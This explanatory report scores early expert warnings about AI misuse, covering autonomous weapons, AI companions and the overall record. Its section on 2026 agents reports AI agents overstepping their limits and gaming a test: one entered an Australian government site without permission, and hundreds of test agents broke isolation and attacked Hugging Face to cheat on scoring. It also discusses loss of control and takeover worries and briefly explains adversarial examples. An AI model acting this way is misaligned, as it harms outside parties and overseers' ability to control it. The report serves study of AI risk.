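Tom Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford and a former Royal Marine, answered the letter on the day it came out. In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, he agreed that the world would be better without autonomous weapons but disagreed that Western governments, universities and companies should therefore renounce them. He argued that a ban is justified only if rivals and enemies also keep to it, which might be possible for advanced weapons that need visible factories and test ranges but was "deeply implausible" for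 weapons that people could build in a basement. He wanted arms-control rules instead.

His point that people could build weapons in basements has held up well. Ukrainian volunteers have assembled attack drones at home from commercial parts, and no inspector could count them all. It is unknown whether a ban would have failed, because governments never agreed on one.

Simpson also questioned the comparison with the Kalashnikov. He argued that the rifle spread partly because the Soviet Union gave it to the insurgents it favoured, not just because it was cheap and simple. After the Soviet collapse, it turned up in failed states and dictatorships. The Libyan case supports him because the Kargu-2 drones came from a government. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed their delivery as a Turkish violation of the arms embargo. If Simpson is right, the supply policies of a few states will determine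 which armed groups get autonomous weapons, at least at first.

Simpson was less convincing on the difference between attack and defence. He argued that only a swarm of drones could stop another swarm, so banning "offensive" weapons made no sense, and that it was "a matter of detail" whether software looked for machines or people. Ukraine's use of interceptor drones against Russian ones supports his first point. But the choice between machines and people matters a great deal to anyone nearby. Kallenborn pointed out that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in their backpack, so a weapon that targets radars will ignore the child. An image-recognition program might mistake the same child for a soldier. In 2021 the ICRC drew the distinction Simpson had dismissed, proposing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on those that target objects.

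Other opponents of a ban argued that robots might kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from firing if the attack broke the laws of war. According to a 2013 UN report that Rešlová excerpts, supporters thought such machines should have to behave as well as humans, not perfectly. The fighting since then has not properly tested their idea. Terminal guidance makes a drone more likely to hit the target its pilot chose, but it does not show whether a machine would choose better.

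### Eleven years of talks after the letter

Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, when the letter appeared. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In December 2021, after eight years of talks, they agreed only to keep talking, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

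On 21 November 2026 governments went slightly further by agreeing that a group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. They will then decide whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Ninety-eight states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient.

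Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but JURIST reports the same outcome.

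Governments have not adopted the ban the signatories wanted, so the ban cannot explain why terrorists still fly their drones by hand.

### Verdicts and lags

| Warning | Verdict | Lag to first case | Lag to thousands of cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots will become a terrorist weapon (Sharkey, 2008) | Partial hit | Just under 10 years | Not established |
| Robots that kill autonomously are here or close (AAAI panel, 2009) | Too vague to score | None | None |
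| Deployment feasible within years (open letter, 2015) | Hit | Just under 5 years, or just over 8 | Not established |
| Arms race (same letter) | Hit | Just over 8 years | Does not apply |
| Cheap mass production (same letter) | Partial hit | Just over 8 years | Not established |
| Sale on black markets (same letter) | Miss so far | No value | No value |
| Use by terrorists (same letter) | Miss so far | No value | No value |
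| Use by dictators or for ethnic cleansing (same letter) | Miss so far | No value | No value |

Sharkey's warning is a partial hit because armed groups did adopt the kind of drone he described, but its autopilot needed no AI and most of their drones had pilots. The lag for his warning ends at the attack on the Russian bases. The letter's claim about terrorists is stricter because it requires a weapon that selects its own targets, and the attacks described above don't meet that condition. The AAAI panel didn't say who would be responsible, and its remark was arguably already true because of the Harpy.

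A working weapon is enough to confirm the feasibility claim, because the claim concerns only what armies could do, not how widely they would do it. The shorter lag assumes that the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya, and the longer one is based on the Saker Scout. Both fit "years, not decades". The arms-race claim took less foresight, because Sharkey had described the start of such a race seven years earlier. Its lag runs to the Replicator announcement. Mass production is a partial hit because a person still usually chooses the target for the cheap drones that armies buy in large numbers. Its lag is also based on the Saker Scout.

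Not all of these hits are cases of misuse. A Ukrainian unit that sends an autonomous drone against a Russian tank may be acting lawfully, although the signatories wanted nobody to have the weapon. The three claims about misuse in the ordinary sense were all scored as misses, and these are the least certain verdicts in the table. Illegal sales are meant to stay secret, and after an attack, investigators would find it as hard as the UN experts did in Libya to establish who or what had chosen the target.

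## Did machines that simulate feelings harm their users?

Machines that simulate feelings have probably seriously harmed some users, but for most people the measured effects are small, and a few are good. These machines are mainly AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. Since 2023, several families have blamed a chatbot for a relative's suicide. Experts saw early on that people would respond to such machines, but they mostly asked what the effects would be rather than predicting them.

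### A question from Asilomar

The AAAI panel's group on ethics and law discussed machines that express moods and emotions. Horvitz and Selman asked about the implications of systems that "appear to care and nurture" without having such feelings. They didn't say who might be hurt, or how. They recommended more research, with help from ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

Horvitz had built such a system, the medical program that answered patients with sympathy. According to The New York Times, a physician told him afterwards that responding to emotion was a great idea, and added, "I have no time for that." The remark helps to explain the later demand for AI companions, because people can talk to them at any time.

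Noel Sharkey had warned about terrorist robots early in 2008. That December, his Science article *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (Sharkey, 2008) described more specific dangers. It covered child-minding robots from Japan and South Korea that could chat, play quiz games and raise an alert if a child wandered off. In tests, children bonded with the robots, and most preferred them to a teddy bear. Sharkey feared that parents would trust the robots with their children and leave them without human contact for many hours a day, or even for several days. Nobody knew how that would affect a child. The nearest evidence came from infant monkeys, which developed severe social problems if they could attach only to inanimate substitutes for a mother.

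He also feared that families would leave old people in the exclusive care of machines. He described Paro, a cuddly robot seal, as a toy that might relieve relatives' guilt but not an old person's isolation. He thought such robots might succeed because people were "systematically deluded" about their relationship with the device. Sharkey and Sharkey later wrote in *The crying shame of robot nannies* that nobody was yet promoting total childcare by robots, but that there were signs it was coming.

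In 2016 the AI100 panel predicted that entertainment systems would hold increasingly human-like conversations and develop "emotion" and "empathy". One risk it listed was that people would have less contact with each other. It also thought human-like interfaces raised new privacy concerns, and cited two experiments. In one, people were more likely to say when they were born if the computer first gave its own build date. In the other, people skipped sensitive questions when the interface was human-like. The effects on disclosure were opposite, and the panel did not say which it expected to be more common.

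### A third of young people

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Few seem to have given up human friends, since about 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship.

Adults use AI in this way too. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, not a companion app. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) reports that 27%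 of adult internet users in the United States have significant emotional or social ties to AI. All these surveys use broad definitions, so somebody who once asked a chatbot for comfort may count the same as somebody who considers it a spouse.

### The deaths and Character.AI

The earliest widely reported case appeared in March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper La Libre wrote that a father of two had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot.

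The best-known lawsuits concern Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to chatbots with distinct personalities. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide at 14, sued the company. She accused it of sexually and emotionally abusing her son (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*). Several more families sued, and in 2026 Character.AI settled the cases for an undisclosed amount. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not market as a companion.

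A settlement does not establish what caused a death, and neither would a count of deaths among users. Character.AI held data on about 21 million people. At the American rate of roughly 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, almost 3,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if none of them used chatbots.

The conversations themselves are better evidence. Harrison Dupré's magazine, Futurism, found that the site let minors use chatbots dedicated to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. But those were failures of moderation, and such material can hurt a child even when the chatbot shows no affection. The AAAI panel's question applies more directly to the claim that children became attached to a machine that seemed to love them.

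Character.AI's collapse is weak evidence about whether its chatbots harmed users. The company ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Lawyers' fees contributed, but the company had always struggled to make a profit, and its chatbots cost far more to run than they earned.

### Relief for an evening, and after a month

The strongest evidence of benefit is in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), where De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than activities such as watching YouTube. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, the relief is temporary and comes from feeling heard. The review also describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion reported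 better well-being than those without one. But De Freitas told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots for the loneliest groups, the old and the young, would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

Chatbots did less well in a longer comparison with human company. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study of 296 first-year students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and some wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The comparison may have favoured human company, because the students who texted each other had apparently met briefly beforehand.

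Kirk and colleagues tested whether imitating feelings is itself harmful. They took an open AI model and identified a pattern in its internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by claiming emotions or showing a personal interest in the user. They could make the model warmer by adding the pattern or colder by subtracting it. They randomly assigned 2,028 participants to different strengths of the pattern and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

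The warmer versions were more appealing at first, but their advantage shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale to 4 by the twentieth conversation. People who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who used the colder versions.

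Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would develop this pattern. If the warm version also discussed personal problems, the figure was one in 11. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and the study lasted only four weeks. Still, this is good evidence that simulated affection creates attachment without the benefits people expect from a friend.

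### Lonely users or lonely-making machines?

Gallup found that young people with AI companions were lonelier than others. This doesn't show that the companions made them lonely, because lonely people have more reason to seek a companion.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely. Half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the other 800 start using a companion, which makes 300 users, 100 of them lonely. If the companions then help 20 of those 100 stop being lonely, a survey would find that 27% of users are lonely, compared with 14% of non-users, and the companions would look harmful even though they had only helped.

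Following the same people over time gives slightly better evidence. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution about inferring cause.

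Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the chatbots intensively tended to continue, and to rely on them more for company. Heavier use was associated with less time spent with other people, which was associated with lower well-being. The effect was very small, and the second survey measured current chatbot use, human contact and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show which changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original users had also dropped out. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who turned to companions for emotional support, which suggests that the risk is concentrated in certain people.

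Random assignment deals with the problem that people choose whether to use AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person from 50th to about 46th in a line of 100 people ordered from least to most lonely. The two-week group also saw more people in person. A difference remained two weeks after the trial among those who answered a final survey.

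The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. It also provides little evidence about simulated feelings, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said that while they went without it, they asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. If the result holds, an assistant can reduce human contact even when it doesn't pretend to be a friend.

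### Secrets for sale

Users told Character.AI's chatbots things they might have told a therapist, and some of the chatbots claimed to be therapists. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a test by consumer groups in which one of these "therapists" promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". In November 2026 the company put users' conversations up for sale with its other assets.

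The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that a company formed that November won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's business with an offer of $24.7 million in cash. In early December, the sale still needed a court's approval. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Character.AI said that it would not transfer the accounts and data of under-18s.

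This is close to what the AI100 panel feared, but the human-like manner may have mattered less than the panel thought. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions made people only about 2.5 points more comfortable with sharing personal information, on a 100-point scale. The average across all versions, including the cold ones, was 68, so people seem willing to confide in a machine whether or not it simulates feelings.

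### No criminal required

Most of the other early warnings were about people who set out to do harm. A chatbot companion built to hold its user's attention and seem to care can harm that user even when it works as designed and nobody intends harm. That makes the harm harder to recognise, because a victim of fraud knows the money is gone, while a lonely teenager may think the chatbot is helping.

A company can alter its product, as Character.AI did for under-18s, but customers may prefer the version that is worse for them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of AI that readily agrees with its users. After three weeks of using it, people were less satisfied with their real social lives. But most people preferred the agreeable AI when given a choice of styles, because it made them feel understood.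 Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found them becoming steadily more relationship-seeking.

### Verdicts and lags

| Warning | Verdict | Lag to first case | Lag to thousands of cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and old people left to robots (Sharkey, 2008) | Miss so far | No value | No value |
| Machines that appear to care (AAAI panel, 2009) | Too vague to score | None | None |
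| Human-like interfaces threaten privacy (AI100 panel, 2016) | Partial hit | Just over 10 years at most | Just over 10 years at most |
| Less contact between people (AI100 panel, 2016) | Partial hit | Just under 10 years at most | Not established |

Sharkey understood how readily people become attached to machines, but he expected the machines to be robots. There is no well-documented case of a family leaving a child or an old person almost entirely to a robot. The AI100 panel gave a likely reason in 2016, which was that reliable moving parts were still expensive. Most home robots then were vacuum cleaners, whereas people can use a chatbot with just a phone. Sharkey may also have been too dismissive of Paro, the robotic seal. In a small randomised trial in a New Zealand care home, published in 2013, residents who spent time with Paro became less lonely than those who did not.

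The AAAI panel identified the right subject seven years before the AI100 report, but it asked a question about implications, which can't be scored as true or false. If the panel had predicted that people would be harmed through attachment to such machines, the lag to the first reported case would have been thirteen and a half years. Horvitz's medical program demonstrated something he thought useful, so it gets no verdict or lag.

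The privacy warning is a partial hit because simulated warmth seems to make people disclose only a little more. Its lags are measured to when Character.AI's chats were offered for sale, and counting earlier leaks from similar services would shorten them. The warning about human contact is a partial hit because the measured effect is small and came mostly from practical use, whereas the panel was worried about entertainment. Its lag is measured to the start of the ChatGPT trial in May 2026, so it reflects when researchers measured the effect rather than when the effect began.

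## How does the whole record add up, and what did the experts miss?

Of the 30 warnings from 2008 to 2016, nine were hits, eight were partial hits, six have not come true so far, and seven were too vague to score. Stricter scoring rules cut the nine hits to one but add no misses. The score may leave out the experts' most serious mistake, because it concerns a danger that the AAAI panel wanted to reassure the public about.

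### The full table

In the table, "strong" means official records or several independent sources support the verdict. "Moderate" means the evidence has gaps or comes mainly from interested parties. "Weak" means the verdict depends on a newspaper's paraphrase, or on the absence of known cases of something culprits or victims would keep quiet about. Lags are in years.

| Year | Source | Harm named | Verdict | Lag to first case | Lag to thousands a year | Evidence |
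|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Sharkey, London speech | Robots as a terrorist weapon | Partial hit | Just under 10 | Not established | Strong |
| 2008 | Sharkey, Science article | Children and old people left to robots | Miss so far | No value | No value | Moderate |
| 2009 | New York Times question | Criminals use synthetic speech | Hit | Just under 10, or 14½ | Not established | Weak |
| 2009 | New York Times question | Criminals mine smartphones | Hit | Almost 14 | Not established | Weak |
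| 2009 | AAAI panel | Robots that kill autonomously | Too vague | None | None | None |
| 2009 | Horvitz and Selman | Malware that learns and reasons | Hit | Just under 16 | Not established | Moderate |
| 2009 | Horvitz and Selman | Long study of individuals, then harm | Partial hit | Just under 8 | Just under 8 | Moderate |
| 2009 | AAAI panel | Machines that appear to care | Too vague | None | None | None |
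| 2009 | Tom Mitchell | Pooled personal data | Too vague | None | None | None |
| 2011 | Acquisti and colleagues | Strangers identified by face | Hit | Under 5 | About 8 | Strong |
| 2013 | Kosinski and colleagues | Private traits inferred from likes | Partial hit | 1¼ | 1¼ | Strong |
| 2014 | Ferrara and colleagues | Bots used to sway elections | Hit | None, use came first | Just over 2 | Strong |
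| 2014 | Ferrara and colleagues | Bots common | Partial hit | None, use came first | Just over 2 | Moderate |
| 2014 | Ferrara and colleagues | Bots change results | Miss so far | No value | No value | Moderate |
| 2015 | Open letter | Autonomous weapons feasible | Hit | Just under 5, or just over 8 | Not established | Moderate |
| 2015 | Open letter | Arms race | Hit | Just over 8 | Does not apply | Strong |
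| 2015 | Open letter | Cheap mass production | Partial hit | Just over 8 | Not established | Moderate |
| 2015 | Open letter | Black-market sales | Miss so far | No value | No value | Weak |
| 2015 | Open letter | Use by terrorists | Miss so far | No value | No value | Weak |
| 2015 | Open letter | Use by dictators or for ethnic cleansing | Miss so far | No value | No value | Weak |
| 2015 | Saxena | Cloned voices fool acquaintances | Hit | 3½, or just over 8 | Not established | Moderate |
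| 2015 | Saxena | Cloned voices fool bank checks | Miss so far | No value | No value | Weak |
| 2015 | Walsh | AI impersonates someone we trust | Partial hit | 3½, or just over 8 | Not established | Strong |
| 2016 | Thies | Image manipulation | Too vague | None | None | None |
| 2016 | Seymour and Tully | Automated phishing | Hit | 7½, or 9 to 10 | Not established | Moderate |
| 2016 | AI100 panel | Human-like interfaces threaten privacy | Partial hit | Just over 10 at most | Just over 10 at most | Moderate |
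| 2016 | AI100 panel | Less contact between people | Partial hit | Just under 10 at most | Not established | Moderate |
| 2016 | AI100 panel | "Nefarious" uses in general | Too vague | None | None | None |
| 2016 | Pistono and Yampolskiy | Malicious AI built on purpose | Too vague | None | None | None |
| 2016 | Expert comment on VoCo | A "security threat" | Too vague | None | None | None |

The 30 warnings come from only 15 sources. The Asilomar discussions and the open letter supply six each, so one well-informed or badly informed group can change the totals a lot.

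The table gives a lag between the warning and the first case for 15 of the 17 hits and partial hits. The median is a little over eight years, and it hardly changes if we use the longer lag wherever the table gives two. However, this median leaves out the six misses, which are all more than 11 years old and still have no case. If we count them as lags of more than 11 years, the median for all 21 warnings is just under ten years, which is a better estimate of how long a specific warning from this period took to come true.

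Only six warnings have a known lag between the warning and thousands of cases a year. The median lag is about five years, which is shorter than the median lag to the first case because harms that grew slowly, or that nobody counts, are left out. Two of the six warnings concern the same Twitter bots, and counting those bots once raises the median to nearly eight years. With so few warnings, the median changes too easily to support a general rule about how fast misuse grows.

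### Three stricter counts

A sceptic could object that the hits are too generous. One way to test this is to leave out everything known only from press reports, which removes Markoff's two questions and two of the vague statements. Another is to require thousands of cases a year before calling anything a hit. Only the warnings about face search and election bots pass that test. (An arms race has no cases to count, so this rule sets that claim aside.)

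The hardest test requires clear evidence that AI added to the harm. Three hits pass it: face search, smartphone mining and intelligent malware. The other hits fail. Election bots often needed only a simple script. AI makes phishing cheaper, but nobody has shown how much more criminals steal as a result. Nobody has shown that autonomous drones have done more harm than piloted ones would have, or measured how much cloned voices add to fraud.

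| Rule | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Without warnings known only from the press | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Hits need thousands of cases a year | 2 | 14 | 6 | 7 |
| Hits need clear added harm from AI | 3 | 14 | 6 | 7 |
| All three rules together | 1 | 13 | 6 | 5 |

The one warning that passes every test is the one about face search from Acquisti and colleagues.

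Under the stricter rules, hits become partial hits but never misses, because in every case somebody did what the experts described. So the experts were fairly good at naming things that people would eventually try. There is much less evidence that they could judge how common a harm would become, or how much of it would be due to AI. The second rule is probably too harsh, though, because "not established" often means only that no agency keeps a count.

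### Warnings that came to little

In 2014 the FBI's intelligence directorate wrote that self-driving technology could make a car "more of a potential lethal weapon than it is today". The Guardian obtained the internal document through a public records request (BBC, 2014). The FBI imagined suspects letting the car drive during a chase so that they had both hands free to shoot at the police. It expected the US to approve such cars within five to seven years. The warning came from outside the AI field, so it gets no score.

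The FBI was about right on driverless cars. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. The shoot-outs the FBI warned about didn't follow. The nearest case, described in Knutsson's *Thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*, is a burglary at a San Francisco yoga studio. Police asked for the Waymo account data and the car's video, but reportedly could not identify a suspect from them.

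Mikko Hypponen, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, made a related claim in March 2016. According to Digital Trends, he said there was "concrete evidence" that Islamic State was developing self-driving cars to replace suicide bombers. The group supposedly planned to seat mannequins with a human heat signature in the cars. A video of such a car had surfaced that January, but the car seemed to be remote-controlled. In 2021 two UN bodies, UNCCT and UNICRI, still listed self-driving cars among the weapons terrorists might use. No terrorist attack with a self-driving car is on record, so Hypponen's warning is a miss so far.

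CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* offers a likely explanation. Most terrorist groups innovate little because failed experiments waste scarce money and embarrass them, and because ordinary vehicle attacks already kill people. A self-driving car offers little to an attacker who can already drive.

AI researchers also got things wrong. In *The Coming Robot Crime Wave*, Sharkey, Goodman and Ross (2010) described machines that would climb through letterboxes and cat flaps to look for keys, robot drug dealers that would destroy their stock if caught, and robots that would help with bank robberies. They thought the wave might be "10 years away or 20 or more", which is too open-ended to disprove. Sixteen years later, gangs fly drugs into prisons with drones, but people steer most of them. In July 2025 the Colombian navy seized an uncrewed submarine that traffickers had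 apparently built for cocaine. Such a vessel was easy to foresee in 2010, because the paper already cited American convictions over remote-controlled drug submarines. The robot burglars are a miss so far because, like Sharkey's child-minding robots, they needed cheap and capable machinery that nobody has yet managed to sell.

Researchers put far more work into adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a program gets the answer wrong. The usual method uses the model's gradients, which measure how much each small change to the input would shift the output. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the model's error, and repeats. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published a picture of a stop sign, altered in a similar way, that a program took for a yield sign. They warned that such a sign might make a car without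 other safeguards behave dangerously.

After about a decade of this research, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues wrote in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that the attacks "remain theoretical". Kevin Eykholt had himself led a well-known 2018 study that fooled a program with stickers on a stop sign. The team examined a published attack in which a hospital worker tricks the software that looks for improper access to patient records. In the version they thought less unrealistic, the worker still had to know of roughly 30% of a week's access requests, or nearly 25,000. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140 that week.

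Self-driving cars have similar protection, because the program that recognises objects is only one part of a system that also tracks them over time and plans the route. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work on attacks that made the recognition software miss over 70% of objects but could still fail to change how the car drove. It also cites doctored patches of road that did pull cars out of their lane in tests. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

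The stop-sign warning has not come true so far. Dietterich and Horvitz's broader warning that people would attack AI systems has proved more accurate, because hackers can now trick language models with ordinary sentences.

Adding the warnings about car bombs, burglars and the stop sign to the main count would raise the misses from six to nine and lower the share of hits among scorable warnings from 39% to 35%. The main count excludes them because they came from a search for failures. But they were quick to find, which suggests that the main table slightly overstates the experts' accuracy.

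### Harms missing from the list

The experts did not foresee sexual deepfakes, and none of the 30 warnings describes a machine that advises an attacker. In January 2025 a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to Breaking Defense (2026), law enforcement called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The article also reports that Islamic State members have asked AI for help with bombs.

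AI may contribute little to such attacks. The man in Las Vegas was a serving special-forces soldier and may have needed little help. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), from the counter-terrorism centre at West Point, found limited evidence that the technology has significantly improved what terrorists can do. It described many of the expected threats as hypothetical.

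A general chatbot has learned from text on almost every subject, so it can advise someone planning a bombing unless its maker prevents it. The AI100 panel assumed that each use of AI would need years of work, in which case hardly anyone would have built a system for that purpose. This assumption may explain the gap in the warnings.

### A reassurance from Asilomar

The AAAI panel did discuss loss of human control over machines, but Horvitz and Selman reported that members were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group on this subject suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It wanted to shift attention to problems that people could act on sooner.

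Horvitz and Selman gave neither a probability nor an argument to support that reassurance. The closest their report comes to a reason is AI's slow progress, which lasted only a few more years. They did recommend research on verifying how complex systems behave, "to minimize unexpected outcomes". The panel's legal group also discussed who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw.

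Sharkey and colleagues were more dismissive in 2010. They wrote that the real and immediate danger was unauthorised people, and that machines with a will of their own were a subject for science-fiction writers. That same month, Hibbard (2010) attacked the panel's advice in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*. He argued that intelligent machines would serve their owners but not everyone else, and he listed mass unemployment, lost privacy, unstable financial markets and robot armies for dictators. Yet he allowed that people might not have to fear losing control of the machines, so he disputed the panel's reassurance without challenging its main doubt.

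### The agents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics without permission. Sean Mitchell reports in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026) that the agent was on a test run about public spending on medicines. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate figures and file names, with no sign of personal details. The government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

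A larger incident followed in July. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills, and some of them had received impossible tasks by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

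Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The exact counts could therefore be somewhat off, but OpenAI has confirmed the attack. OpenAI says an internal prototype, not intended for release, was mainly responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

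No person used these agents to attack anyone, so the incidents aren't misuse and don't change the score. The incidents alone don't refute the panel either. Its members doubted there would be a large-scale loss of control, and the known damage was limited. They called radical outcomes unlikely rather than impossible, and they gave no date. The agents were trying to get a high test score, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

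Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that later agents would hide inside an AI company's computers and gradually take over its work. She presented this as her personal view, and the percentage is an impression rather than a measurement. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, which could be true but would not have made the attack less harmful to Hugging Face.

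The incidents do count against the advice to reassure people. The panel treated loss of control mainly as a fear held by the public and novelists. Within 17 years, a leading company had lost control of hundreds of its agents for several days without knowing what they were doing. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but the investigators could not find out why, and Greenblatt notes that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

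Other AI researchers had described the underlying problem before the end of 2016. That June, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which warned that a system might find ways to earn its reward without doing the task its makers intended. Their example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, and so switches off its own vision. Six months later, OpenAI published a video of a program that was supposed to win a boat race but drove in circles, hitting the same targets for points. About ten years after that, the same fault led to an attack on another company.

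## How much weight should today's misuse warnings get?

A specific warning from people who know the technology is good evidence that somebody will eventually try what it describes. It is weaker evidence of when that will happen, and weaker still of how much damage will follow. Fraud and hacking happen as many separate cases, so warnings about them justify modest preparation and a careful count of cases. An engineered epidemic deserves a lot of attention even if its probability is small, because the first one could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

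### Why so many hits prove so little

Of the 23 early warnings definite enough to score, 17 have had at least one case, partly because so much time has passed. Four had a case by the end of 2016, and between six and ten did by the end of 2020, depending on which voice thefts and drone attacks are counted. The share can only rise, because a warning without a deadline can still come true at any time, and once it has, it stays counted.

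Vague wording can also make a warning look accurate, because some event will eventually fit it. The main count excluded seven vague statements, and most of the hits described a recognisable act, such as identifying a stranger from a photograph. But few of the warnings included a prediction of how common the act would become, which is what a police force or a bank most needs to know.

People also remember successes better than failures. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) opens with three predictions from past editions of the annual review, all of which had come true. The review's full record is 33 hits out of 69. Scoring whole documents reduces this bias, but forgotten documents could still change the results. If they contain another 23 specific warnings, none of which came true, the share of outright hits falls from 39% to 20%.

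Successful prevention makes a good warning look like a false alarm. One way to detect this is to compare those who heeded the warning with those who didn't. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong, even in countries that had done much less, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. Early warnings about AI included thieves using cloned voices to pass banks' voice checks. Nobody has documented a case, perhaps partly because banks also look at a caller's number and location.

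### The odds before and after a warning

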